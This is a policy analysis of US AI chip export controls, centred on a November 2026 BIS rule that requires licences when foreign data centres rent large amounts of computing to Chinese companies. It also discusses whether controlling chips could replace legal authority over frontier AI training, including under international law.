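Egan and others who defend chip controls reply that efficiency helps everyone, including the developers with the most chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a little over sixfold in two years. If a leading developer's clusters grow at that rate for two years while its methods become 36 times as efficient, the effective computing power of its training runs increases about 225 times. A developer with a fixed number of chips gets only the 36-fold increase, so its models improve greatly but it falls further behind the leader.

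Egan also argues that following a known method is much cheaper than finding a new one, because finding one takes many experiments, which need chips too. Kaplan agrees on this point. Although the training runs he reports are small, he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The state of Chinese AI in 2026 partly supports this reply. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much of it as China's whole AI industry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, a small fraction of the world's.

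In late 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by only months, although China had so much less hardware that a lag of years might have been expected. Distillation, rented chips and efficient designs like Kimi K3's probably explain much of why the lag was so short, though nobody has worked out how much each contributed. It would presumably have been even shorter if Chinese companies had been free to buy as many chips as they wanted.

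A lag of months is more useful to a government competing for leadership than to one trying to keep a particular dangerous capability out of certain hands. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models the second government's problem. Each potential user weighs what a capability is worth to them against the cost of getting it. Once a frontier developer has shown that the capability is possible, the cost falls every year, and more people find it worth paying. Enforcement gets harder as their number grows, even if the rules stay the same.

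In this model, export controls raise the cost, so enforcement fails later. Sytsma would use the extra time to protect whatever else a person needs to turn an AI model into a weapon. For biological weapons, that might mean laboratory materials, which could remain scarce long after the AI model had become cheap to train.

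## November 2026: the rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, to close the rental gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before public comment, on 19 November. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, adds five countries to those where advanced chips need a licence, and formally removes the diffusion rule.

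BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The release came during the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed. At the time, Morrison Foerster noted predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's handling of chip diversion.

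### Who needs a licence under § 744.24

The control on data centres is in a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. It covers the chips in entry 3A090, the servers in 4A090, and related software and technology. It also covers products that meet the same performance limits but that BIS lists elsewhere, for example as encryption equipment. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The usual allowance for foreign-made goods with little American content does not apply, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control by building a few controlled chips into a larger foreign machine.

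Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these items within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the items will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere abroad, including Japan or Norway. Indirect access counts too, so if a Malaysian operator leases servers to a Singaporean cloud company that rents them to a developer in Shanghai, the computing counts as supplied to the Shanghai developer.

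The seller must have this knowledge at the time of the transaction and, as elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This check covers more customers than the licence requirement does. For example, a Singaporean start-up with a few Chinese shareholders would need a closer look, but supplying it would not require a licence under § 744.24 unless its headquarters or ultimate parent were in one of those countries.

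The control applies regardless of what the customer's model is for, unlike the policy statement of May 2025. Even if a Shanghai company only wants to train a chatbot, the operator's supplier needs a licence if the company will get access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS also intends the control to cover running finished models, which the 2025 statement left out.

BIS will review applications case by case. This is a milder policy than the presumption of denial it has generally applied to sales of the most tightly controlled chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so BIS could let a company rent chips that the company would not be allowed to buy.

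### How much computing 12 million TPP is

The threshold converts to H100s and training operations by the method used for the earlier rules:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at peak

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days

This amount of computation is less than a quarter of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and about a forty-third of the diffusion rule's threshold for model weights. The new threshold is one sixty-sixth of the 790 million TPP that the diffusion rule allocated to each Tier 2 country, and less than half of what that rule let a single company buy each year without a licence. However, the allocation was a limit for a whole country, while the new threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, and companies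 can apply to exceed it.

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. About 200 GB300s are enough, which is fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. At 16-bit precision, though, those 200 chips would perform only about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. The electricity figures support this, since servers with 760 H100s need just under 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS advised sellers in 2025 to look more closely. But the rule counts the computing supplied to companies from D:5 countries and Macau, so a very large data centre with only a few small Chinese customers could stay below the threshold.

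It is unclear whether BIS adds an operator's Chinese customers together. Its introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing for companies, in the plural. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would be well under the limit separately but over it together, so an operator that wants to be safe will add them up.

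Like the earlier limits in TPP, the threshold does not restrict how long a customer can use the chips. A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s for a year at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations without a licence. Better training methods will also make small rentals more useful. If the computing needed for a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, then in a little over two years a 90-day run at the threshold will be enough to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today. If the computing needed halves every eight months instead, that will take about three and a half years.

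### Splitting the work between data centres

BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If linked sites in Johor and Singapore each supply 500 H100s to a Chinese developer, BIS counts 1,000.

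Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat the sites as linked, and whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate from their other computing. It also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

The rule is harder to apply when a customer links the data centres itself. A developer in Shanghai might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Together, the 7,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, minus what the developer lost to slow connections between the sites. Each operator would be below the threshold and might not know about the others. BIS could argue that the developer had turned the ten sites into linked data centres, but it would still have to show that an operator or supplier knew about the arrangement.

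### Changes of use and existing customers

BIS requires a licence for a change of use as well as for new shipments, so the rule covers chips that were already in Malaysia and Singapore. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local hospitals and banks, and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The Malaysian company needs a licence before the rental begins, even though the chips stay on the same racks. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

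Services that were already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. The rule's stated penalty for continuing without a licence is to "face future export restrictions", which could mean that a data centre operator loses access to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The rule could cover Tencent's contract with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, which have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the threshold. If Tencent was already using enough of them to be covered when the rule took effect, and not just for exempt recommendation software, the provider must have a licence by February to continue. The diffusion rule would have required permission only if Tencent used the chips for one of the largest training runs.

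There is also a 30-day grace period for some shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the next video a social media user sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Chinese companies run a lot of this software in Southeast Asia. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) gives TikTok's local operations as an example of what the exemption could protect.

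The exemption could be worth a lot. Thailand this year approved a TikTok infrastructure project worth $24.8 billion, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. But the processors that rank videos can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need some way to tell what its customer is running. Many cloud providers avoid looking at customers' work. A contract limiting the chips to recommendations would help the operator show good faith, but it would not stop the customer from using them for something else.

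### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS wrote that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This ends the anomaly of 2023, when BIS required licences for Oman but not for Singapore. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

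The requirement has no minimum quantity, so a Malaysian university needs a licence for a single H100 server. It excludes companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the seller files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Garekar expects this exclusion to create two classes of operator in Singapore, with local companies needing licences that Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not.

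The diffusion rule had also favoured American cloud companies, but it let each place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. The new exclusion has no such limit. It also helps a narrower group of companies, because a Japanese or German company with a data centre in Johor gets no benefit from being based in an allied country.

American ownership removes only the licence requirement for the five countries. An American company in Johor still needs a licence under § 744.24 if it rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. The table gives examples of how the two requirements combine.

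| Activity after 19 November 2026 | Licence because of the country? | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 500 H100s for local customers | yes | no |
| An American cloud company imports 50,000 H100s into Malaysia for local customers | no, if the seller reports | no |
| The same American company starts renting 5,000 of them to a Shanghai AI developer | no, if the seller reports | yes |
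| A Norwegian operator rents 700 H100s in Norway to a Chinese company | no | no |
| A French company imports 100,000 H100s into Norway and trains a frontier model for itself | no | no |

A smaller set of changes concerns chip factories. BIS already presumed that advanced logic chips from foreign factories were AI processors for data centres unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The new rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the designer is in a country where AI chips need a licence. Garcia Herrero explains that TSMC and Samsung will need licences for chips designed in China or the four Southeast Asian countries. Without this change, a Chinese company might have set up a design firm in Malaysia and ordered its own AI processors from Taiwan.

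### What happened to the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule had been in the regulations but not enforced for 18 months. In the same document, BIS deleted the rule's worldwide licence requirement, most of its licence exceptions, and 4E091, the classification for the weights of advanced closed models. In most countries outside the three older lists of 2023 and the five new ones, buyers without a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau can again import advanced chips without a licence.

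Now that 4E091 is gone, an American developer can store the weights of a frontier model in Malaysia, or give them to a Malaysian company, without a licence under that entry. The rules also no longer distinguish between training runs above and below 10^26 operations. An Emirati or Indian company with enough chips can train a closed model of any size unless its licence or its government's agreement with Washington prevents it.

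BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule: a licence exception for companies that need advanced chips for manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which puts H100s made in Taiwan under the EAR wherever they are going. The new control on data centres depends on that worldwide scope. If BIS had gone back to a list of destinations, some chips that TSMC sends to Japan could have fallen outside the EAR, and BIS would have had no basis for requiring a licence when a Japanese company rented them to Tencent.

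### Controlling the chip instead of the service

The rule keeps most of BIS's earlier position that renting out computing power is not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows that position considerably without overturning it. BIS controls the shipment of chips to the operator, or the operator's decision to put them to a new use, and requires a licence because the operator sells computing power.

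As written, the rule does not cover chips already in the United States, because nobody exports, reexports or transfers them in a foreign country when a Chinese company logs in. A developer in Shanghai could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24, while the same rental in Johor would require a licence. A January 2024 proposal to make American cloud providers identify foreign customers would have covered the Virginia data centre, but BIS never finished it.

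Whether BIS has the power to do this depends mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The act requires the government to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, whether by Americans or foreigners. It also lets the Commerce Department identify end uses that threaten national security. Like the EAR, it counts a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer.

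The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a strong legal basis for applying the rule to new shipments. A seller who sends servers to Johor is plainly exporting or reexporting them, and BIS has long required licences for exports for particular uses, such as missiles or, since 2022, Chinese supercomputers. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese companies already needed licences to receive the same chips abroad.

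BIS's case is weaker for chips already in use. An operator could argue that it bought its H100s to rent out computing and still uses them that way, so the end use is the same whoever the customer is. On that view the operator is the end user, not the customer, which is close to what BIS had assumed in its cloud opinions. BIS can reply that running a general cloud service and supplying a large cluster to a Chinese AI developer are different uses, just as a machine tool's use changes when its owner switches from making cars to making missiles. The statute does not define end use precisely enough to settle the matter.

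The hardest case for BIS is a service that began before the rule and has not changed. For example, a Malaysian operator might have rented 5,000 H100s to Alibaba since 2024, with no recent shipment or change of use. That may be why BIS threatened such operators with restrictions on future exports, which it clearly has the power to impose. In explaining the rule, BIS also took a position on the legality of earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions "significant but contestable". Garekar writes that it was not illegal for these data centres to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until BIS acted in November.

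A court may never decide the question. Foreign data centres that depend on American chips have good reason not to sue BIS, which licenses the chips' export, and the 2018 act exempts BIS's export control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging federal agencies. A company that sued would probably have to argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers. If a judge did interpret the statute, the judge would not have to defer to BIS's reading, because the Supreme Court ended that requirement for ambiguous statutes in 2024.

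### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been considering a more direct response, the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler of New York. The bill would add remote access to the activities the government can control under the 2018 statute. It would cover foreign persons who use a controlled item over the internet or another network from a different location. Its supporters argued that Congress had written the statute for physical goods, software and technical data, and that a Chinese company could benefit from a banned chip without receiving it.

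The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Export controls can also pass as part of a larger bill. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers are trying to put several such measures into the annual defence bill.

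The bill is limited evidence that BIS lacks the power it claimed in the November rule. Opponents of the rule could argue that Congress would have little reason to grant a power that BIS already had. But judges are generally reluctant to draw conclusions from bills that have not become law, and members of Congress often vote to confirm a power whose limits are disputed. The bill would also go further than the rule by letting BIS regulate remote access itself, without having to find a shipment or a change of use. BIS could then, in principle, reach Chinese customers of data centres in Virginia.

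### How governments responded

BIS announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that those countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. Malaysia and Singapore sell far more than computing time to the United States, so import restrictions could do them more damage than losing some data centres.

Singapore's government said within hours that it was studying the rule and talking to affected companies. In a joint statement that Garekar quotes, two ministries said that Singapore did not condone companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' export controls. They were also discussing the rule's scope with American officials and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access". That could mean an exemption like the one for American companies, or at least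 faster licences. But Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help with its own smuggling investigation, despite repeated requests.

Two days after the United States released the rules, CNA reported that Malaysia had told its data centres to comply with them. When BIS put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List the following week, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would not let the country become a channel for evading export controls and would act against anyone who broke Malaysian law.

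Neither government can easily refuse, because both countries' data centres need American chips and BIS can cut off an individual operator without its government's consent. The two governments have tried to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, and Wen lists this neutrality among the region's attractions for investors. The rule makes neutrality harder, because an operator must now investigate whether its customers are Chinese and may have to turn away those that are.

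### Early effects on investment

Estimates of how much business is at risk vary widely. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of Southeast Asian data centre capacity linked to China at 32 to 63 per cent. Both figures include some capacity that the rule would not stop, because it serves exempt recommender systems or does not use advanced chips.

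Lenders were among the first to react. Garcia Herrero expects financiers to lose from the rule along with Chinese AI companies, which dominate the region's rental market. Yicai Global reports that a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese customers recently asked to extend its loans, and its lenders delayed the decision while they made further checks. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that funders had become more selective but had not fled the market. Projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply, could have trouble raising money.

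Supply may have tightened too. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had notified Dell, Supermicro and other partners that it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If this is accurate and the pause covers every buyer, it goes further than the rule, which still lets American companies in those countries receive chips without a licence. A short pause would make sense while Nvidia works out how to file reports and check customers, but a long one would suggest that it considers the risk of a mistake too high so soon after Megaspeed.

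For the rest of the American industry, much depends on the comments due in January. Morrison Foerster urges cloud providers, chip designers and data centre companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations. American cloud companies could gain customers from competitors in Southeast Asia, which the rule burdens, but they too will need licences for large Chinese customers abroad.

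People in China's industry expect companies there to rely more on domestic hardware. The insider who described Nvidia's pause said Chinese internet companies would build new data centres with Chinese servers next year, even if this was slower and less profitable, because none of them dared to fall behind in AI. Huawei may struggle to meet that demand, since it is already short of memory chips. Beijing could relieve some of the shortage by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and the loss of rented computing gives Chinese developers a stronger case for requesting this.

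Chen Jingwei, a data centre specialist, told Yicai Global that Southeast Asian operators would look for customers outside China or try other processors, including Chinese ones once these improve. Finding other customers is safer, because BIS's guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips means that installing them would be a considerable risk for an operator that still wants to buy from Nvidia.

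## Whether control of chips can replace legal authority over training

Since November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been able to stop a Malaysian operator from renting a large cluster to a Chinese company, although no American law regulates the training the company would do there. A government with this much power over chips might decide it does not need such a law. Legislation on training is hard to pass, and applying it in other countries invites disputes, whereas chip buyers already accept American licence terms.

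The authority in question is extraterritorial reach over training: a state's legal power to regulate the act of training outside its territory, whoever supplied the chips. Control of chips can replace it only if five things are true:

1. Frontier training needs chips that some government controls.
2. The government that wants to regulate training is also the one that controls the chips.
3. Chip licences can carry rules about training.
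4. Those rules still bind the operator after the chips arrive.
5. Officials can find breaches and punish them.

The case for relying on chips draws on four properties described in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). Large clusters are easy to detect, owners can keep others from using them, anyone can count chips and measure their performance, and few companies make chips. Algorithms have none of these properties, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares chipmaking with nuclear trade. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

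Belfield, however, would use access to chips to reward states that regulate frontier training, not to replace law. O'Keefe (2024) proposes something similar in *Chips for Peace*. Neither goes so far as to claim that control of chips could fully replace legal authority over training.

### Whether frontier training needs controlled chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories adapt to limits on hardware. It accepts that the controls have reduced their computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still used better memory management and synthetic data to release a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that export controls assume larger training runs are the main way to make models more capable, and that it has become less certain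 that those runs are the right point to control. Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations adds to that uncertainty.

Egan's reply, that better methods also help the developers with the most chips, applies here too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting chips with devices that enforce rules on their use. It argues that the developers with the most chips can use their stronger models to build defences against what smaller developers will be able to do later. On this view, regulators need to govern only the most advanced models at any given time. The Hudson Institute adds that China's best AI chips are falling further behind American ones.

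That answer suits a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. But a safety rule usually concerns a fixed danger, such as a model that can help someone make a pathogen, and each year developers need fewer chips to train such a model. The first premise therefore holds for the largest training runs of any given year but gradually stops being true for any particular capability.

### Whether the regulator controls the chips

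Only the United States comes close to meeting this condition. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If a developer breaks the law, California can seek a fine, but it cannot withhold chips, because the federal government controls export licensing. BIS has no duty to enforce a state's safety rules.

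The European Union and the United Kingdom likewise have no say in whether BIS licenses H100s for a data centre in Riyadh, so they cannot use American chip licences to enforce their own training rules. A study of allied export law reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that American allies often have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or the Entity List, although they can generally impose some controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

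Europe has one powerful lever, because the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government can use this lever only against chip factories. If it stopped ASML from supplying TSMC in order to punish one laboratory in Texas, it would hurt every company that buys TSMC's chips.

Allies could do more by acting together. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the chip supply chain by value. They could refuse chips to developers that ignored a shared safety rule, but they would first have to agree on the rule and on who decides when a developer has broken it. That agreement would amount to most of a treaty on training.

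Even the US government can use chip export controls for only some AI safety goals. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. An export condition meant to keep models from helping terrorists would fit those purposes, but one meant to protect consumers from an unreliable chatbot would not.

### Whether a chip licence can carry rules about training

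BIS has already written a rule of this kind. Under the diffusion rule, approved data centre operators in most countries would have needed permission to train a closed model above 10^26 operations. A licence could also require visits from outside inspectors or safety tests before a training run.

It is hard to know what a chip licence should require. Sastry and colleagues call the allocation of computing power "a blunt tool for public policy" because it works only if officials can tell in advance which users will do harm. Most large data centres run harmless and risky work on the same machines. When BIS licenses 50,000 chips, neither BIS nor the operator can predict what models customers will train on them three years later, or which tests will then be useful.

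BIS could keep the chip licence's condition up to date by requiring the operator to follow whatever American safety rules for frontier training are in force when a run begins. But somebody would have to make those rules, and the licence would only add a penalty for breaking them.

Controlling training through chips also depends on their export requiring a licence. In autumn 2026, a company with no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country could import any number of H100s into Norway or Japan without one. BIS could restore the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, but it would again be asking allies to accept American supervision of their data centres, this time to control a few training runs among many ordinary purchases.

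### Whether the rules bind after delivery

Chip controls can legally replace authority over training, because chips remain subject to the EAR wherever they go and an operator may need a licence for a new use or user. In practice, the main threat against a foreign operator is the loss of future chips. Belfield thinks this threat is strong because new generations overtake the best stockpiled chips within a few years or even months.

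The threat works best on a company that expects to compete for years. A developer that needs only one more training run has less to lose. Consider an approved operator with 100,000 H100s under the diffusion rule, which required reports twice a year:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

The operator could have completed six training runs of 10^26 operations each between consecutive reports. BIS could then have cut off the operator's chip supply, but the models would already have existed, and anyone with access could have copied the weights.

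Changes to the chips themselves might prevent a forbidden training run. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that slows down or stops unless a regulator keeps renewing its digital licence. They also describe a system in which chips run a large job only after several parties have each signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They call such measures "highly speculative" and warn that a hacker could use a remote off switch to disable important computing infrastructure.

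Officials could also misuse the power to turn off chips, and foreign buyers would know it. Egan reports that even close US allies have called for computing power that does not depend on American suppliers. Chips that Washington could turn off would give them another reason to seek it.

### Whether officials can find and punish breaches

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three abilities that export controls assume: checking how buyers use chips after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping restricted companies from getting the same computing power through the cloud or from many weaker chips. The controls provide none of them. The November 2026 rule requires licences for large cloud rentals to Chinese companies, but BIS still relies on suppliers and data centres to identify customers.

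Cloud providers could supply some of the missing information. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose "compute accounting". Providers already record how many chips each customer has and for how long, for billing, and can use those records to work out an upper limit on the size of the customer's largest training run. Counters on the chips, electricity use and traffic between machines give a closer estimate. They can also help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's code or data.

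A determined customer could disguise its work or split it among several providers to stay below a reporting limit, as money launderers do with bank deposits. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track how fast each customer uses computing power as well as the total, and share limited information with each other. They are more worried about developers that own their data centres or have close financial ties to their cloud provider, as many frontier developers do, because both sides then profit from a false report.

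An export official could not determine whether a model is safe from even an accurate count of operations. Belfield proposes assessing safety by having developers submit a structured safety argument before a frontier training run and let independent testers examine the model afterwards. A regulator needs authority over the developer to demand either. A chip licence can provide that authority only where the developer, or a data centre operator acting for it, has agreed to such terms in return for chips.

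### Keeping chips from a rival and keeping developers at home

How serious these weaknesses are depends on what a government wants from the controls. If it wants China to have less computing power, every chip it withholds helps, whatever the chip's intended use. If it wants American laboratories to pass a safety review instead of training abroad to avoid one, it needs to affect how a particular developer uses its chips and has no need to limit how many the developer gets.

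The US rules are meant to limit a rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the November rule was intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In support, it cites threats such as better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that governments have so far used control of computing power to limit or deny American adversaries' access to advanced AI.

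The rules do little to stop American developers from training models abroad. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries excludes companies with an American parent if the seller files reports. If Congress required a safety review before large training runs in the United States, a Californian laboratory could avoid it by training its model on 100,000 H100s in Johor, unless the law also covered training abroad. BIS would learn from the seller's reports that the chips had gone to Malaysia, but not necessarily what the laboratory was doing with them. In Norway, the laboratory would not need the exclusion.

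The diffusion rule would have done somewhat more, because its condition on approved operators applied to American cloud companies. It would have kept the largest closed training runs out of places like Johor unless BIS agreed. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the rule placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies, where an American laboratory could have trained any model.

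The two aims can also conflict. BIS favours American companies abroad to keep chips from China, because it trusts them more than local operators and can punish them more easily. But it would have to restrict those same companies to keep American developers from avoiding a safety law.

It is uncertain how much a government should worry about developers leaving. Belfield fears that some country will become a "compute haven" that attracts developers with lax rules. O'Keefe expects states to be tempted to loosen their laws to attract capital and talent. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country imposes strict duties on cloud companies, the riskiest projects may move to places with less scrutiny. So far, the best-supported case of offshore frontier training, by Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia, resulted from a shortage of chips. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved a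 training run to avoid a safety rule, but few governments have had rules strict enough to give developers a reason to move.

### What international law allows

International law distinguishes between making rules about conduct abroad and enforcing them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state generally needs permission to enforce its law on another state's territory. American agents cannot seize a server in Johor without Malaysia's consent, even if the server's owner has broken a licence condition.

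States have more freedom to make rules, and usually justify them on one of five grounds.

| Ground | When a state can claim authority | Application to training |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The conduct takes place in the state | Malaysia can regulate any training run in Malaysia |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has substantial effects in the state | Possible, but the effects are hard to show before a model exists |
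| Nationality | The person or company belongs to the state | The United States can regulate American companies and citizens anywhere |
| Protection | The conduct threatens the state's security | Strongest for models meant for weapons or espionage |
| Universality | The conduct is one of a few grave crimes, such as piracy or genocide | Does not cover AI training |

The effects and protection grounds for jurisdiction are the most disputed, because a government can stretch them to cover almost anything it dislikes. Nationality is much less controversial, although two states may still give the same company conflicting orders.

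The foreign direct product rule doesn't fit easily into any of the five, because it rests on the American software or machinery used to produce a chip. The chip's maker and owner may both be foreign, and the owner may have no other connection to the United States.

European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982. President Reagan wanted to stop the Soviet Union from building a gas pipeline to Western Europe, so he extended US export controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain forbade several companies to comply. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver its equipment despite the American ban. The court found that international law did not support applying the ban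 to a Dutch company. Reagan lifted the measures that November.

The US government can argue that the chip rules protect its security, and that foreign companies accept American terms when they choose American technology. The second argument is weaker for a buyer with no realistic alternative. Still, large foreign manufacturers such as TSMC follow the rules, and allied governments have mostly bargained over them rather than openly defying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method to more chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own.

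Controlling chips does not let the United States avoid a dispute over extraterritorial law. If Congress forbade American companies to train certain models anywhere in the world, the law would rest on the companies' nationality, which other states accept as a basis for jurisdiction more readily than the way a chip was made.

### Authority over a state's own companies and people

The United States already regulates some of what its companies do abroad. Since 1977, for example, it has prohibited them from bribing foreign officials. A law on training could likewise require an American developer to pass a safety review before any training run above a certain size, wherever the data centre is. The developer's executives, bank accounts and many of its customers would be in the United States, so the government could enforce the law without entering another country.

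Subsidiaries complicate legal authority over training abroad, because international law generally treats a company as belonging to the state where it is incorporated. An American laboratory's subsidiary incorporated in Abu Dhabi is an Emirati company. Congress dealt with the same problem in its Iran sanctions, which since 2012 have penalized an American parent if a foreign company it owns or controls does prohibited business with Iran. A training law could likewise make the parent responsible for its subsidiaries' training runs.

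A law based on nationality does not reach foreign developers, and a company can change its nationality. If the law also covered individual Americans, as the existing controls on support for Chinese chipmaking do, they would remain bound. A laboratory could still move abroad, but it would have to leave behind or replace many of its engineers.

### Conditions on selling in a market

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based or train their models. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever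 is higher, and require them to withdraw a model from the market. None of this requires the EU to control chips. But the Act has little power over a company that stays out of the EU market, or over a government that trains a model for its own military.

### Duties on cloud providers

A state can also regulate the companies that rent out computing power. Heim and colleagues propose that these companies identify large customers, keep records, check what customers report about their training, and cut off a training run if a regulator orders it. This would let a government intervene during training, which market rules rarely allow.

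When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, American law did not give the government enough power to make cloud providers monitor and restrict their customers' AI training. The emergency powers act behind the proposed rule on identifying cloud customers lets the president restrict transactions with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency, and it does not cover American customers. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies, but Heim and colleagues thought this fell short of continuous monitoring. No authority at the time explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

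American cloud companies also run data centres in other countries, under those countries' laws. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act to let investigators demand data that American providers stored abroad. A similar law could require reports on training runs in an American company's data centre in Frankfurt, but it might conflict with European privacy law. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which could then share some of the information with Washington.

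### Treaties that use chips as an incentive

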